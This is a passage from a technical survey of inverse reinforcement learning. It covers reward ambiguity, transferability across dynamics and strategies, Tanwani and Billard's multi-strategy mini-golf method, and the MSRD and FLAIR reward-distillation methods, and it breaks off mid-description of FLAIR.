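# Transfer of Learned Rewards across Tasks, Embodiments and Strategies in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

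## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what it means to reuse it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that start from observed behaviour and infer a reward function, a rule for scoring what happens, under which that behaviour would score well. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Engineers use IRL when a task, such as driving, is easier to show than to specify. Much of its appeal is the hope that a reward learned in one setting can be used to train a machine for another setting where a copy of the original behaviour would be useless.

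### The decision problem and its inverse

Both kinds of learning usually describe the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of making decisions in sequence. For a taxi driver crossing a city, the *state* is the stretch of road she is on, and the *actions* are the turns she can make at its end. The *dynamics*, or transition law, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A left turn puts her on the street to the left when the road is dry, but may not when it is icy. A *reward* function R assigns a number to each state or, in some versions, to each pair of state and action or each step from one state to the next. A slow street might have a reward of −3 and a fast one −1. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that where she goes next depends on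 her current state and action, not on how she got there.

A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, in each state. Its value is the discounted reward it earns on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | π ]

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value. In the inverse problem, the learner has demonstrations instead of a reward. Demonstrations are records of what a person, program or robot (the demonstrator) did in each state.

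### Why infer a reward instead of copying the actions

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem, and several algorithms for it, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They argue for learning rewards because the reward function, rather than the policy, is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" way to define a task, a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A reward function defines what matters without specifying an action for every situation, as a policy must, so a planner can use it to work out the actions again when the situation changes.

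Behavioural cloning, the obvious alternative to IRL, uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the demonstrations, treating them as examples of which action to take in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) compares the two on a drive across a city. The cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has little basis for choosing a turn at a junction the demonstrator never visited. An IRL learner might instead infer that the demonstrator prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and it can apply that preference to streets that weren't in the demonstrations.

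Even when the city stays the same, a clone's small mistakes carry it into states missing from the demonstrations, where it makes larger ones. This is called covariate shift. Engineers can correct much of it by asking the expert what to do in the states the clone reaches. But this doesn't help when the expert's own policy is the wrong one to copy, which Gammelli and colleagues point out may well be the case for a learner whose dynamics, shape or capabilities differ from the expert's.

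*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives early evidence for the "succinct" part of Ng and Russell's claim. Its experiment used a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried a reward, and moves failed 30% of the time. The IRL method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than methods that copied actions needed. It had 64 weights to learn, whereas a policy has to cover 16,384 cells. But it also used the grid's dynamics, through an exact solver, and the copying methods did not. The experiment used only one grid, so it did not test the "transferable" part of the claim.

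### Linear rewards and feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng made the problem manageable by supposing that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state (whether the car has just hit another, which lane it is in) and w is a list of weights, one per feature, that the learner doesn't know. The expected discounted total of each feature under a policy goes by the name of *feature expectations*:

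μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π ]

The value of a policy is then V(π) = w · μ(π), so the only thing about a policy that affects its value is how much of each feature it collects.

This gives a guarantee for imitation. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two policies' values differ by at most ε for any weights of length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses this guarantee by repeatedly finding the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then training a new policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is at most ε.

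The learner can therefore match the demonstrator without finding the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that their method may not find them. This is convenient for imitation but a serious problem for reuse, because feature expectations depend on the dynamics as well as the policy. If the dynamics change, the two policies' feature expectations may no longer match, and the weights, which are the only thing that could be carried over, are not guaranteed to be the true ones.

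### A demonstrator who is not perfect

Real drivers miss turnings and take the scenic route. If a learner insists that every demonstration is optimal, it may find no sensible reward that fits. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced optimality with a probability. When actions have certain outcomes, the chance that the demonstrator takes a path ζ is

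P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where f(ζ) adds up the features along the path and Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to one. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely. A path worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely.

The exponential form has the highest entropy of any distribution over paths that reproduces the demonstrator's average features, meaning that it adds no preference beyond what those averages require. To fit it, the learner compares the average features in the demonstrations with those the model predicts, and raises the weight of any feature the model underpredicts. At the best fit the two averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

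Chance in the environment complicates matters, since a model that favours random-looking paths will favour risky actions too. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the usual remedy, which is to count only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices. The demonstrator then maximises reward plus a bonus for that randomness, and the resulting policy is

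π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

In this formula, Q(s, a) is the reward she can expect, including later bonuses, from taking action a in state s and then continuing to act in the same way. V(s) is the corresponding value of the state. She takes better actions more often, but not always. Most of the theory of reward transfer assumes such an *entropy-regularised* demonstrator.

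### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Even a complete record of what the demonstrator does in every state would not uniquely determine the reward, because a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy.

The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, or any other constant. If every street gives the same reward, every route is optimal, including the one the demonstrator took. The maximum-entropy model rules out this case because a driver with a constant reward, and the same number of turns at every junction, would choose among the turns at random. But adding a constant k to a sensible reward in a process that never ends raises the value of every policy by the same amount, k/(1 − γ), so no behaviour can reveal it.

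Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. A perfect maximiser would behave identically after this rescaling, but Gleave and Toyer note that larger rewards make an entropy-regularised demonstrator less random. How often she chooses the worse option is therefore evidence of how strongly she prefers the better one, provided the model can be trusted to distinguish a strong preference from low randomness in her choices.

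*Potential shaping* is harder to spot. Choose any function Φ of the state, call it a potential, and add to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the present one:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Give a bridge a potential of 10 and everywhere else 0, and let γ be 0.9. Driving onto the bridge now earns an extra 9. Driving off it costs 10, but one step later, so the cost is worth 9 at the moment she drove on. The detour gains her nothing. The same cancellation happens along any path, and over an endless trip the only term left is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where she started and on nothing she does afterwards. (Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere.)

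Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping of this kind never changes the optimal policy, and that no other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, is guaranteed to preserve it without further assumptions about the MDP. Gleave and Toyer show that shaping does not change the entropy-regularised policy either. A learner therefore cannot determine from the demonstrations whether the driver likes bridges or likes what lies beyond them. This hardly matters in the source environment, but if the learner has represented a shaped reward as a function of state and action alone, that reward can produce the wrong policy once the dynamics change. Demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*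 (2026).

A more ordinary source of ambiguity is that demonstrations cover only some situations. Gleave and Toyer observe that many candidate rewards imply different optimal policies, but these policies may differ only in states that no demonstration reached. Features that always occur together cause the same problem. In a city where every fast road is also wide, a driver's choices cannot show whether she cares about speed or width, and the learner may infer either. A mistake would go unnoticed until someone used the reward in a city with fast, narrow roads.

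### What may change between learning and reuse

"Transfer" covers several quite different demands, which affect different parts of the MDP.

The demonstrator's *strategy* may change while the task stays the same. Two drivers can both reach the airport, one by the motorway and one by back streets, because they weigh speed and stress differently. In IRL this is a difference in reward. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, each for two minutes, and learned separate weights for every style. The weight on collisions was −0.106 for a driver who kept to the right lane and left the road to avoid other cars, and +0.108 for one who drove beside the road and swerved back in to hit them. Neither reward would work for the other driver. Only a part that the styles share could be reused, and learning each style from scratch does not isolate that part.

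A change of *task* also alters the reward, but here the goal itself is different. Ziebart and colleagues studied an early and fairly mild case. They used GPS records covering more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and modelled the road network with over 300,000 states. Each trip had its own destination, and so strictly its own MDP. They assumed that the reward for taking a road does not depend on the destination, so they could learn one set of weights over 22 road and turn features from all the trips. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's, against 72% for a model that took the fastest route. The best rival IRL model reached 78%. The shared weights therefore carried over to new trips, at least well enough to beat the fastest-route model. But the researchers supplied each destination, and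 the roads and drivers were the same throughout.

When the *dynamics* change, the true reward stays the same but actions have different results. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train a policy for another car in another city. Changing the car changes only the dynamics. Changing the city also introduces new states, so the form of the reward matters. Scores for individual streets in Pittsburgh are useless in Boston, but a penalty per mile of motorway still applies.

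A new body, or *embodiment*, is usually the most drastic change, since it can change the actions, the dynamics and part of the state description at once. A robot with a two-fingered gripper cannot reproduce the finger movements of a human hand, and a reward that scores finger positions does not apply to it. The reward has to depend on something both bodies can affect, such as where the cup ends up.

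### What would count as success

One could check whether the learned weights resemble the true ones, or whether the learned reward explains the demonstrations. Neither is quite the point. Shaping can make a perfectly good reward look nothing like the original, and a reward can explain every demonstration and still fail elsewhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's definition goes straight to the use. Fix the learned reward r̂, find the policy π̂ that is optimal for it under the new dynamics P, and score that policy by the demonstrator's true reward r*. The learned reward is *ε-transferable* to a set of dynamics if, for every P in the set,

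max over π of J(r*, π) − J(r*, π̂) ≤ ε

where J is the value under P, plus the bonus for randomness if the model has one. The left-hand side is the *suboptimality*: how much true reward is lost by training on the learned one. A single ε has to cover the whole set, so an excellent result in nine environments does not excuse a disaster in the tenth. When the task or the strategy changes, the natural extension is to score the new policy by the new task's or the new demonstrator's true reward.

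In experiments, the "optimal" policy is the one produced by *retraining*, which means training a new policy from scratch on the fixed learned reward. A poor score may therefore be due to the training algorithm rather than the learned reward. Running the same algorithm on the true reward gives a fair ceiling for comparison.

That comparison needs a true reward, which researchers have in a simulation because they wrote it themselves, but generally don't have for human demonstrators. Abbeel and Ng could not score their driving styles this way, so they watched the results and compared feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues measured how well they predicted routes, which is informative about the drivers' preferences but does not measure how much reward a retrained policy would earn.

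## Learning several strategies in simulated mini-golf: Tanwani and Billard

A change of strategy leaves the task, dynamics and body unchanged, so it ought to be the easiest kind of change to handle. Tanwani and Billard (2013), in *Transfer in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Strategies*, studied it with a simulated robot arm that learns to play mini-golf like several different experts. All the experts play on the same field and have linear rewards over the same features, so only their weights w differ. The learner knows the features and dynamics but not the weights. It learns from the experts one after another, and the aim is to make each new expert easier to imitate by reusing work done for the earlier ones.

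### Earlier methods for mixed demonstrations

Three earlier methods also dealt with demonstrators who have different rewards, but they process all the demonstrations at once.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, treated the problem as one of clustering. Their learner receives trajectories (records of states and actions) without labels to show which intention lay behind each. It fills in the labels by expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting a model when part of the data is missing. The user chooses a number of clusters, K, and each cluster starts with random reward weights. The learner then computes the probability that trajectory i belongs to cluster j,

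z_ij ∝ ρ_j ∏ π_j(a | s)

where ρ_j is the cluster's estimated share of all trajectories, π_j is the slightly random policy that its reward implies, and the product runs over the steps of the trajectory. Next it runs IRL again for every cluster, counting each trajectory in proportion to z_ij, and goes back to the probabilities. In a 5 by 5 grid with puddles, where one expert walked around the puddles and another ignored them, 12 trajectories and K = 5 produced two distinct policies and three duplicates.

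The clusters also help the learner handle a new demonstrator. From a single trajectory, it estimates the probability that the demonstrator belongs to each cluster, averages the clusters' rewards weighted by those probabilities, and trains a policy on the average. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested this in a highway simulator with four driving styles, using a new driver who avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road. The method worked better than learning from the new trajectory alone or pooling all the drivers as if they were one.

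Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, gave each demonstration its own reward but assumed that all the rewards come from one unknown distribution. Evidence about one demonstrator therefore changes what the learner expects of the next. They tried two joint priors over rewards and policies. The first puts probabilities on the reward and on how randomly the demonstrator acts, which together determine a policy. The second puts probabilities on the policy and on how far it falls short of optimal, and derives the plausible rewards from those. On randomly generated problems with one 50-step demonstration per task, the advantage of the first prior grew with more demonstrations, while a model that assumed one common reward slowly got worse.

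Choi and Kim (2012) point out in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* that this approach does not group trajectories with similar rewards, while EM needs the number of clusters in advance. Their own method uses a Dirichlet process mixture, which leaves that number open. Before accounting for how well a trajectory fits, the method gives it a probability of joining an existing cluster that is proportional to the cluster's size, and a probability of starting a new one that is proportional to a constant α.

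Choi and Kim measured success by suboptimality, the amount of true reward lost. With three simulated highway drivers, the average loss was 0.35 for their method, 0.89 for EM with K = 6, and 4.53 for EM with K set to the correct value of 3, because EM often got stuck in a poor solution. The earlier drivers' rewards helped modestly in inferring the reward behind a new driver's trajectory, with a loss of 0.32 against 0.41 for learning from that trajectory alone.

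Some of these difficulties remain. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that early EM methods typically need K and hand-made features, and that the Bayesian methods are hard to run in continuous spaces because they require so much computation. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reports a similar limitation in an EM method for sorting students by their behaviour, which could handle only discrete states. Mone and colleagues first group trajectories with similar behaviour, then learn a reward for each group. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) allows the intention to change partway through a trajectory.

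Tanwani and Billard do not need to sort demonstrations by strategy, since their learner receives each strategy's demonstrations separately. They focus on the effort required to learn one strategy after another.

### Strategies as points

Their approach is geometric. A policy's feature expectations are a list of k numbers, one per feature, so every policy corresponds to a point in k-dimensional space. The learner estimates each expert's point by averaging the discounted features over that expert's demonstrations. By Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the learner can imitate an expert by finding a policy whose point is close to the expert's.

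The learner can reach points that no single stored policy occupies by using a *mixed policy*. It picks one of its policies at random at the start of an episode, with fixed probabilities, and follows that policy to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of the policies in it. Two policies therefore give the learner every point on the line segment between them, and three give it a triangle. In general, the region it can reach is the *convex hull* of the points. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) cites a theorem that makes it easy to turn a mixture into an ordinary policy that randomises at each step and has the same feature expectations.

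This lets Tanwani and Billard relax the usual assumption that the expert is optimal for a single reward. The expert's point need only lie inside the hull of the points that policies can reach. An expert who pursues one reward in some games and another in the rest would satisfy this condition.

A learner that knew the optimal policies at all the corners of the hull could match any such expert immediately. But finding them all is infeasible, because the mini-golf task has 24 actions in each of 4,536 states and therefore 24^4,536 deterministic policies, a number with more than 6,000 digits. The demonstrations narrow the search to the part of the hull that experts use.

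To reach an expert's point, Tanwani and Billard use the projection method, the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms. The learner starts with any policy and takes its feature expectations as the current point, μ̄. It then repeats three steps:

1. Set the weights to the difference between the expert's point and the current one, w = μ_E − μ̄.
2. Find the optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s), and compute its feature expectations.
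3. Draw a line from μ̄ to this new point, and move μ̄ to the place on the line that is nearest to μ_E.

For example, a field could have two holes, A and B, and two features that measure how close the ball is to each. If each feature lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, neither can have a discounted total above 10. Suppose one policy always plays for A and has feature expectations (10, 0), another always plays for B and has (0, 10), and the expert has (7, 3). A learner that starts with the first policy sets its weights to (−3, 3). The best policy for those weights is the one that plays for B, and the line between the two policies' feature expectations passes through (7, 3). The learner can therefore match the expert's feature expectations by playing for A in 70% of games and for B in 30%.

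But the weights that led it there penalise closeness to A, the expert's favourite hole. They set the search direction and do not estimate what the expert wants.

Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection method, with a slight modification, is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 technique for minimising a convex function over a convex set. The basic algorithm can be slow, partly because policies added early lose their weight in the mixture only gradually once they are no longer useful. Zahavy and colleagues added "away steps", which reduce the weight of such policies directly. The number of iterations needed to get within a distance δ of the expert then grows like log(1/δ), whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows slightly faster than 1/δ².

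### Reusing policies for the next expert

Finding an optimal policy takes the most computation, because it requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem at every iteration. Tanwani and Billard reduce this computation in several ways.

When a new expert arrives, the learner doesn't start from an arbitrary policy. It looks at the hull of all the feature expectations it has stored so far and finds the point u in that hull nearest to the new expert's:

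minimise ‖u − μ_E‖, where u = Σ λ_i μ_i, λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ λ_i = 1

If u is close enough to μ_E, the learner stops and mixes the policies it already has, choosing policy i with probability λ_i. Otherwise, it uses μ_E − u as the first set of weights and continues with the projection method.

For each new set of weights, the learner starts its search for the optimal policy from the stored policy that does best under the new reward. To find it, the learner multiplies the weights by each stored policy's feature expectations, which gives that policy's value without further simulation. The best policy, π_init, is the starting point for value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of how good each state is. This method requires the experts to share the same dynamics, since the stored feature expectations would otherwise be wrong.

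Reinforcement learning already had a version of this idea for tasks whose weights are known. In *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues (2008) kept a cache of learned policies and used it to speed up learning when only the feature weights changed. They reported significant transfer in a simplified real-time strategy game. A good enough cache can make further learning unnecessary. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) describe how to build a *convex coverage set*, a collection of policies that contains an optimal one for every possible weighting of the features. Tanwani and Billard want only a small collection that is good enough for the strategies their experts use.

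They therefore store a new policy only if it is *ε-better*, meaning that its value under the new weights exceeds that of every stored policy by at least ε. The learner makes three checks and, if any fails, keeps π_init and moves on.

It begins by measuring how far the new weights w are from each set of weights w_i that it has already dealt with. Suppose that the stored policy π_i is optimal for w_i, and that some new policy with feature expectations μ is ε-better at w. Then

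w · (μ − μ_i) ≥ ε and w_i · (μ − μ_i) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives (w − w_i) · (μ − μ_i) ≥ ε. A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths. Each of the k features totals between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the length of μ − μ_i is at most √k/(1 − γ). It follows that

‖w − w_i‖ ≥ ε(1 − γ)/√k

If the new weights are closer than this distance to any old ones, no ε-better policy exists and the learner can skip the search. In mini-golf, k is 13 and γ is 0.9, so for ε = 0.5 the distance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9)/√13, or about 0.014. Each weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so this check probably catches little except weights nearly identical to old ones.

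If the weights are far enough apart, the learner looks for a list of feature totals, each between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), that would beat π_init by ε at the new weights without beating any stored policy at that policy's own weights. These conditions are linear inequalities, so solving them is much easier than finding a policy. If they have no solution, no ε-better policy exists. Finding a solution doesn't prove that one exists, because the totals may not correspond to anything a player could do.

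The learner only then runs value iteration from π_init. It stores the resulting policy if the actual improvement is at least ε and discards it otherwise. A larger ε should therefore mean fewer searches and fewer stored policies, but a looser match to the expert.

### The grid world and the mini-golf field

Tanwani and Billard first tried the method on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with nine actions, which succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise moved the learner at random. Five features measured closeness to randomly chosen cells, and ten random sets of weights represented ten experts. The error was the distance between the expert's and the learner's estimated feature expectations, averaged over the experts. It fell sharply as the number of demonstrations per expert rose from 1 to 50 and was slightly higher for larger values of ε. Transfer reduced computing time and the number of stored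 policies compared with learning from each expert separately. It helped even with a single expert, since the learner can reuse policies from earlier iterations of the same search.

The mini-golf field has five holes and eight wall segments. The state is the ball's position on an 81 by 56 grid, and an action is a shot in one of four directions at one of six speeds. The 13 features measure the ball's distance from each wall segment and each hole. The expert, a computer program, computed optimal policies for 100 random sets of weights and chose one for each hole, based on the policy's value and how often it sank the ball there. The learner saw 100 demonstrations of 50 time steps for each of these five strategies.

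For the test, the expert drew 50 mixed strategies, each a random mixture of the original five, and the learner had to match them using the policies it had stored. The results are averages over five runs:

| Setting | Computing time (s) | Policies stored | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 333.5 | 250 | 0.901 ± 0.117 | 0.931 ± 0.096 |
| ε = 0.1 | 310.5 | 14.2 | 0.972 ± 0.089 | 0.778 ± 0.030 |
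| ε = 0.2 | 188.7 | 12 | 0.971 ± 0.068 | 0.797 ± 0.032 |
| ε = 0.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 1.025 ± 0.073 | 0.794 ± 0.038 |

At ε = 0.5, the learner with transfer needed less than a quarter of the time and about a thirtieth of the policies that the projection method needed without transfer. The saving in time is more convincing, because the projection method's total of 250 policies depends on the iteration limit. The method failed to converge on any of the five strategies, so it ran for the maximum of 50 iterations that Tanwani and Billard allowed for each, and it kept a policy from every iteration whether or not the policy was useful.

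That failure is not surprising, because for 13 features and γ = 0.9, Abbeel and Ng's bound guarantees a distance of 1 only after thousands of iterations. The bound is for the worst case, and the baseline reached an average distance of about 0.9 in 50 iterations, but its search was still unfinished. Discarding redundant policies, or using the away steps that Zahavy and colleagues later proposed, might have narrowed the gap in storage without any transfer between experts.

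The time saved also depends heavily on ε. At ε = 0.1, the learner stored only 14 policies but took only 7% less time than without transfer. Presumably the quick checks seldom ruled anything out at this setting, so the learner ran value iteration and then discarded the result. Tanwani and Billard add that value iteration is fairly quick on this problem even from a random start. They expect much larger savings where a robot has to find each policy from samples that are hard to collect, but they did not test this.

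The loss of accuracy appears small. Training error rose from 0.901 to 1.025 at ε = 0.5, but the reported spreads overlap, and test error fell from 0.931 to 0.794. Tanwani and Billard do not explain why about eight policies should have lower test error than 250.

The low test error is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. If the learner has matched each of the five training strategies to within some distance, it can match any mixture of them to within the same distance by mixing its five solutions in the same proportions. Apart from sampling noise, good results on the test strategies therefore follow from good results in training. Tanwani and Billard acknowledge that they assume new strategies lie inside the hull of those already seen. A harder test would have been an expert outside the hull, such as one who took more care to avoid the walls than any of the first five. The learner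 could still learn such a strategy, but its stored policies might not contain a good match.

It is also hard to tell from the error alone how well the learner plays. Two points in this feature space can in principle be 36 units apart, but the five strategies may be much closer together, so an error of 0.8 may not be small relative to the distances between them. The count of balls sunk is easier to interpret. Tanwani and Billard compared how often the expert and the learner sank the ball in each hole for the 15 strategies they plotted, ten of them from the test set, and judged that the learner had reproduced the mixtures.

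The robot is a seven-jointed arm, but the decision problem includes only the ball's position and a choice of shot, not the arm's joints. The robot therefore matters less to these results than its description suggests. Tanwani and Billard worked entirely in simulation and left the real arm, continuous states and actions, and unknown dynamics to future work.

### Policies carry over, but not a reward

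*Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a later method for learning a series of tasks from a shared basis, describes Tanwani and Billard as using previously learned reward functions. Their learner keeps its old reward weights, but mainly to decide whether a new search is worthwhile. To imitate the next expert, it reuses its stored policies and their feature expectations. Tanwani and Billard say that they match feature expectations instead of recovering the expert's reward. In the two-hole example, the match is exact, so the final weights are (0, 0), and every policy is optimal under that reward.

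In this respect, the older clustering methods come closer to reward transfer because they produce a reward that can be carried over. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average learned rewards and train a new policy on the average, and Choi and Kim measure the loss of such a policy. Neither group changed the dynamics between learning and reuse.

If someone relaid the mini-golf field with slower turf, the experts' preferences would stay the same, but the stored policies would hit the ball too softly and their feature expectations would be out of date. Even the experts' own feature expectations might be impossible to reach. A learner with the experts' true weights could replan its shots for the new surface. Tanwani and Billard's learner doesn't have these weights, so it would need new demonstrations.

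The method also does not separate what the experts have in common from what distinguishes them. The five training strategies aim at five different holes, which makes them almost different tasks, but all of them presumably involve keeping the ball off the walls. The learner does not represent that shared preference. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) developed reward distillation to isolate the reward that demonstrators share when they go about the same task in different ways.

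## Separating a shared task reward from each demonstrator's strategy

When several people demonstrate one task in different styles, fitting a single reward to all of them blurs the styles together. Fitting a separate reward to each person avoids this but leaves less data for each reward. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the shortage of data is partly a problem of coverage, because demonstrations of a single task tend to stay in a small part of the state space.

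In *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Habryka (2018) measured both drawbacks in a 9 by 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. They wrote three rewards that differ only in how they value the metals. A favours silver, B favours gold, and the third favours both. The learner had to infer one of these rewards from a few trajectories, and it also had 1,000 trajectories for each of the other two. Pooling all the demonstrations worked for the reward that favours both metals, but for A and B the resulting policies never earned a positive total reward, even in the best of five runs. When the learner used only trajectories for the target reward, it needed at least 50 to produce a good policy.

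Their own method fits separate weights θ_i to each reward but adds a penalty proportional to ‖θ_i − θ̄‖², the squared distance from the average weights θ̄. It found a near-optimal policy from two trajectories in all five runs.

The average roughly represents what the demonstrators share, but Gleave and Habryka use it only to help infer the individual rewards. They also warn against applying the same penalty to the parameters of a neural network, where a small change in one parameter may affect the reward much more than a large change in another.

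### A reward in two parts

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, set out to learn the shared part itself. They mention earlier work on airline pilots whose styles varied so much, even on a prescribed flight plan, that it was more practical to learn from one trajectory and ignore the rest. Their method, multi-strategy reward distillation (MSRD), uses all the demonstrations. It models the reward behind strategy i as

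R_i(s, a) = R₀(s, a) + α_i S_i(s, a)

where R₀ is a task reward common to everyone, S_i is a reward for the strategy, and α_i is a weight that the user chooses. A separate neural network represents each of these rewards. The learner knows which strategy each demonstration belongs to. Chen and colleagues also assume that demonstrators care more about completing the task than about their style, so that every demonstration is close to optimal for R₀.

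MSRD builds on adversarial IRL, in which a policy learns to imitate the demonstrations while a discriminator learns to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. For each strategy, the discriminator uses R_i to compute D_i(s, a), the probability that a step came from a demonstration. The reward networks are trained to maximise

Σ_i ( E_demo[ log D_i ] + E_policy[ log(1 − D_i) ] − α_i E[ |S_i(s, a)| ] )

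The first two terms are high when the discriminator classifies steps correctly. The third is a penalty on the size of the strategy reward.

This penalty comes from *distillation*, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of others. In an initial formulation, each strategy had its own complete reward network, with a penalty on its distance from the shared network. But the difference between R_i and R₀ is α_i S_i, so Chen and colleagues could learn S_i directly and penalise its size. The shared network then learns from every strategy's discriminator at once, and the strategy networks don't first have to learn something worth distilling. Since the penalty applies to the network's output, it also avoids the problem with parameters that Gleave and Habryka describe.

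The penalty moves common structure into R₀, because only preferences that set a demonstrator apart are worth storing in a strategy network. For example, if 20 demonstrators all value an upright pole at 5 points and every α_i is 1, storing those 5 points in each of the 20 strategy networks gives a total penalty of 100, while storing them in the shared network gives a penalty of zero.

Chen and colleagues say that a larger α_i gives the strategy more influence and therefore calls for a stronger penalty. But in this objective, doubling α_i and halving S_i changes neither the combined reward nor the penalty. The choice of α_i therefore does not, in principle, affect which split is best, though it may affect how training proceeds.

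Training cycles through the strategies. For each one, the learner runs the current policy to collect trajectories, draws the same number from the demonstrations, and updates R₀ and S_i. It then scores the policy's trajectories with the combined reward R_i and uses the scores to improve the policy. Updating R₀ only at the end of each pass through the strategies can make training more stable.

### Results in simulation and on a table-tennis robot

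Chen and colleagues tested MSRD on two simulated tasks. In the inverted pendulum, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and the true reward falls as the pole tilts. In the hopper, a one-legged robot with three joints earns reward for moving forward. The demonstrators were programs trained on the task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from one another. They produced 20 strategies for the pendulum, most of which held the pole at different angles, and two for the hopper, hopping and crawling.

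The researchers then scored a varied set of good and bad trajectories with both the learned task reward and the true one. The two scores had a correlation of 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the hopper, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for ordinary adversarial IRL, which learns a single reward. The pendulum's learned task reward was highest when the pole was nearly upright, while one strategy reward favoured leaning left and another favoured leaning right.

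The strategy rewards were less accurate. Across the 20 pendulum strategies, their average correlation with the true diversity bonus was 0.779, compared with 0.635 for adversarial IRL trained on each strategy alone. The comparison gives MSRD an advantage, because a reward learned from a single strategy also has to include the task reward.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the high task-reward correlations. Chen and colleagues built the demonstrators' rewards by adding a style bonus to a task reward, which is the form MSRD assumes. They also rescaled rewards to between 0 and 1 within each strategy, so the correlation could be high even if the learned task reward consistently gave one style higher values than another.

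In the table-tennis study, ten students guided a robot arm by hand through forehand and backhand push, slice and topspin strokes. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. It did best with topspin, successfully returning 90%.

Chen and colleagues had no true reward for comparison, so they checked the learned task reward on nine demonstrations. It averaged 1.476 for the originals and 1.284 after they edited the records to show a failed return. The drop is consistent with a reward for returning the ball, but the edited records may also have scored lower because they looked unlike anything in the demonstrations.

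### Adding a strategy only when a mixture fails

MSRD needs a label for every demonstration and has to train on all of them together. FLAIR, introduced by Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022) in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, instead receives unlabelled demonstrations one at a time. It keeps a shared task reward and a growing collection of strategies, each with its own reward and policy. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, from earlier the same year, describes a precursor with the same set-up.

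When a new demonstration arrives, FLAIR looks for a mixture of stored policies that reproduces it. In mini-golf, Tanwani and Billard's learner picked one stored policy for a whole game. FLAIR instead averages the policies' actions at every step, using fixed weights, so a topspin stroke and a slice can combine into something like a push. It tries random weights and measures how much the states each mixture visits differ from those in the demonstration. If the difference for some mixture falls below a threshold, FLAIR stores that mixture's weights. Otherwise it trains a new policy by adversarial IRL and adds it as a new strategy only if it matches the demonstration better than the best mixture does.

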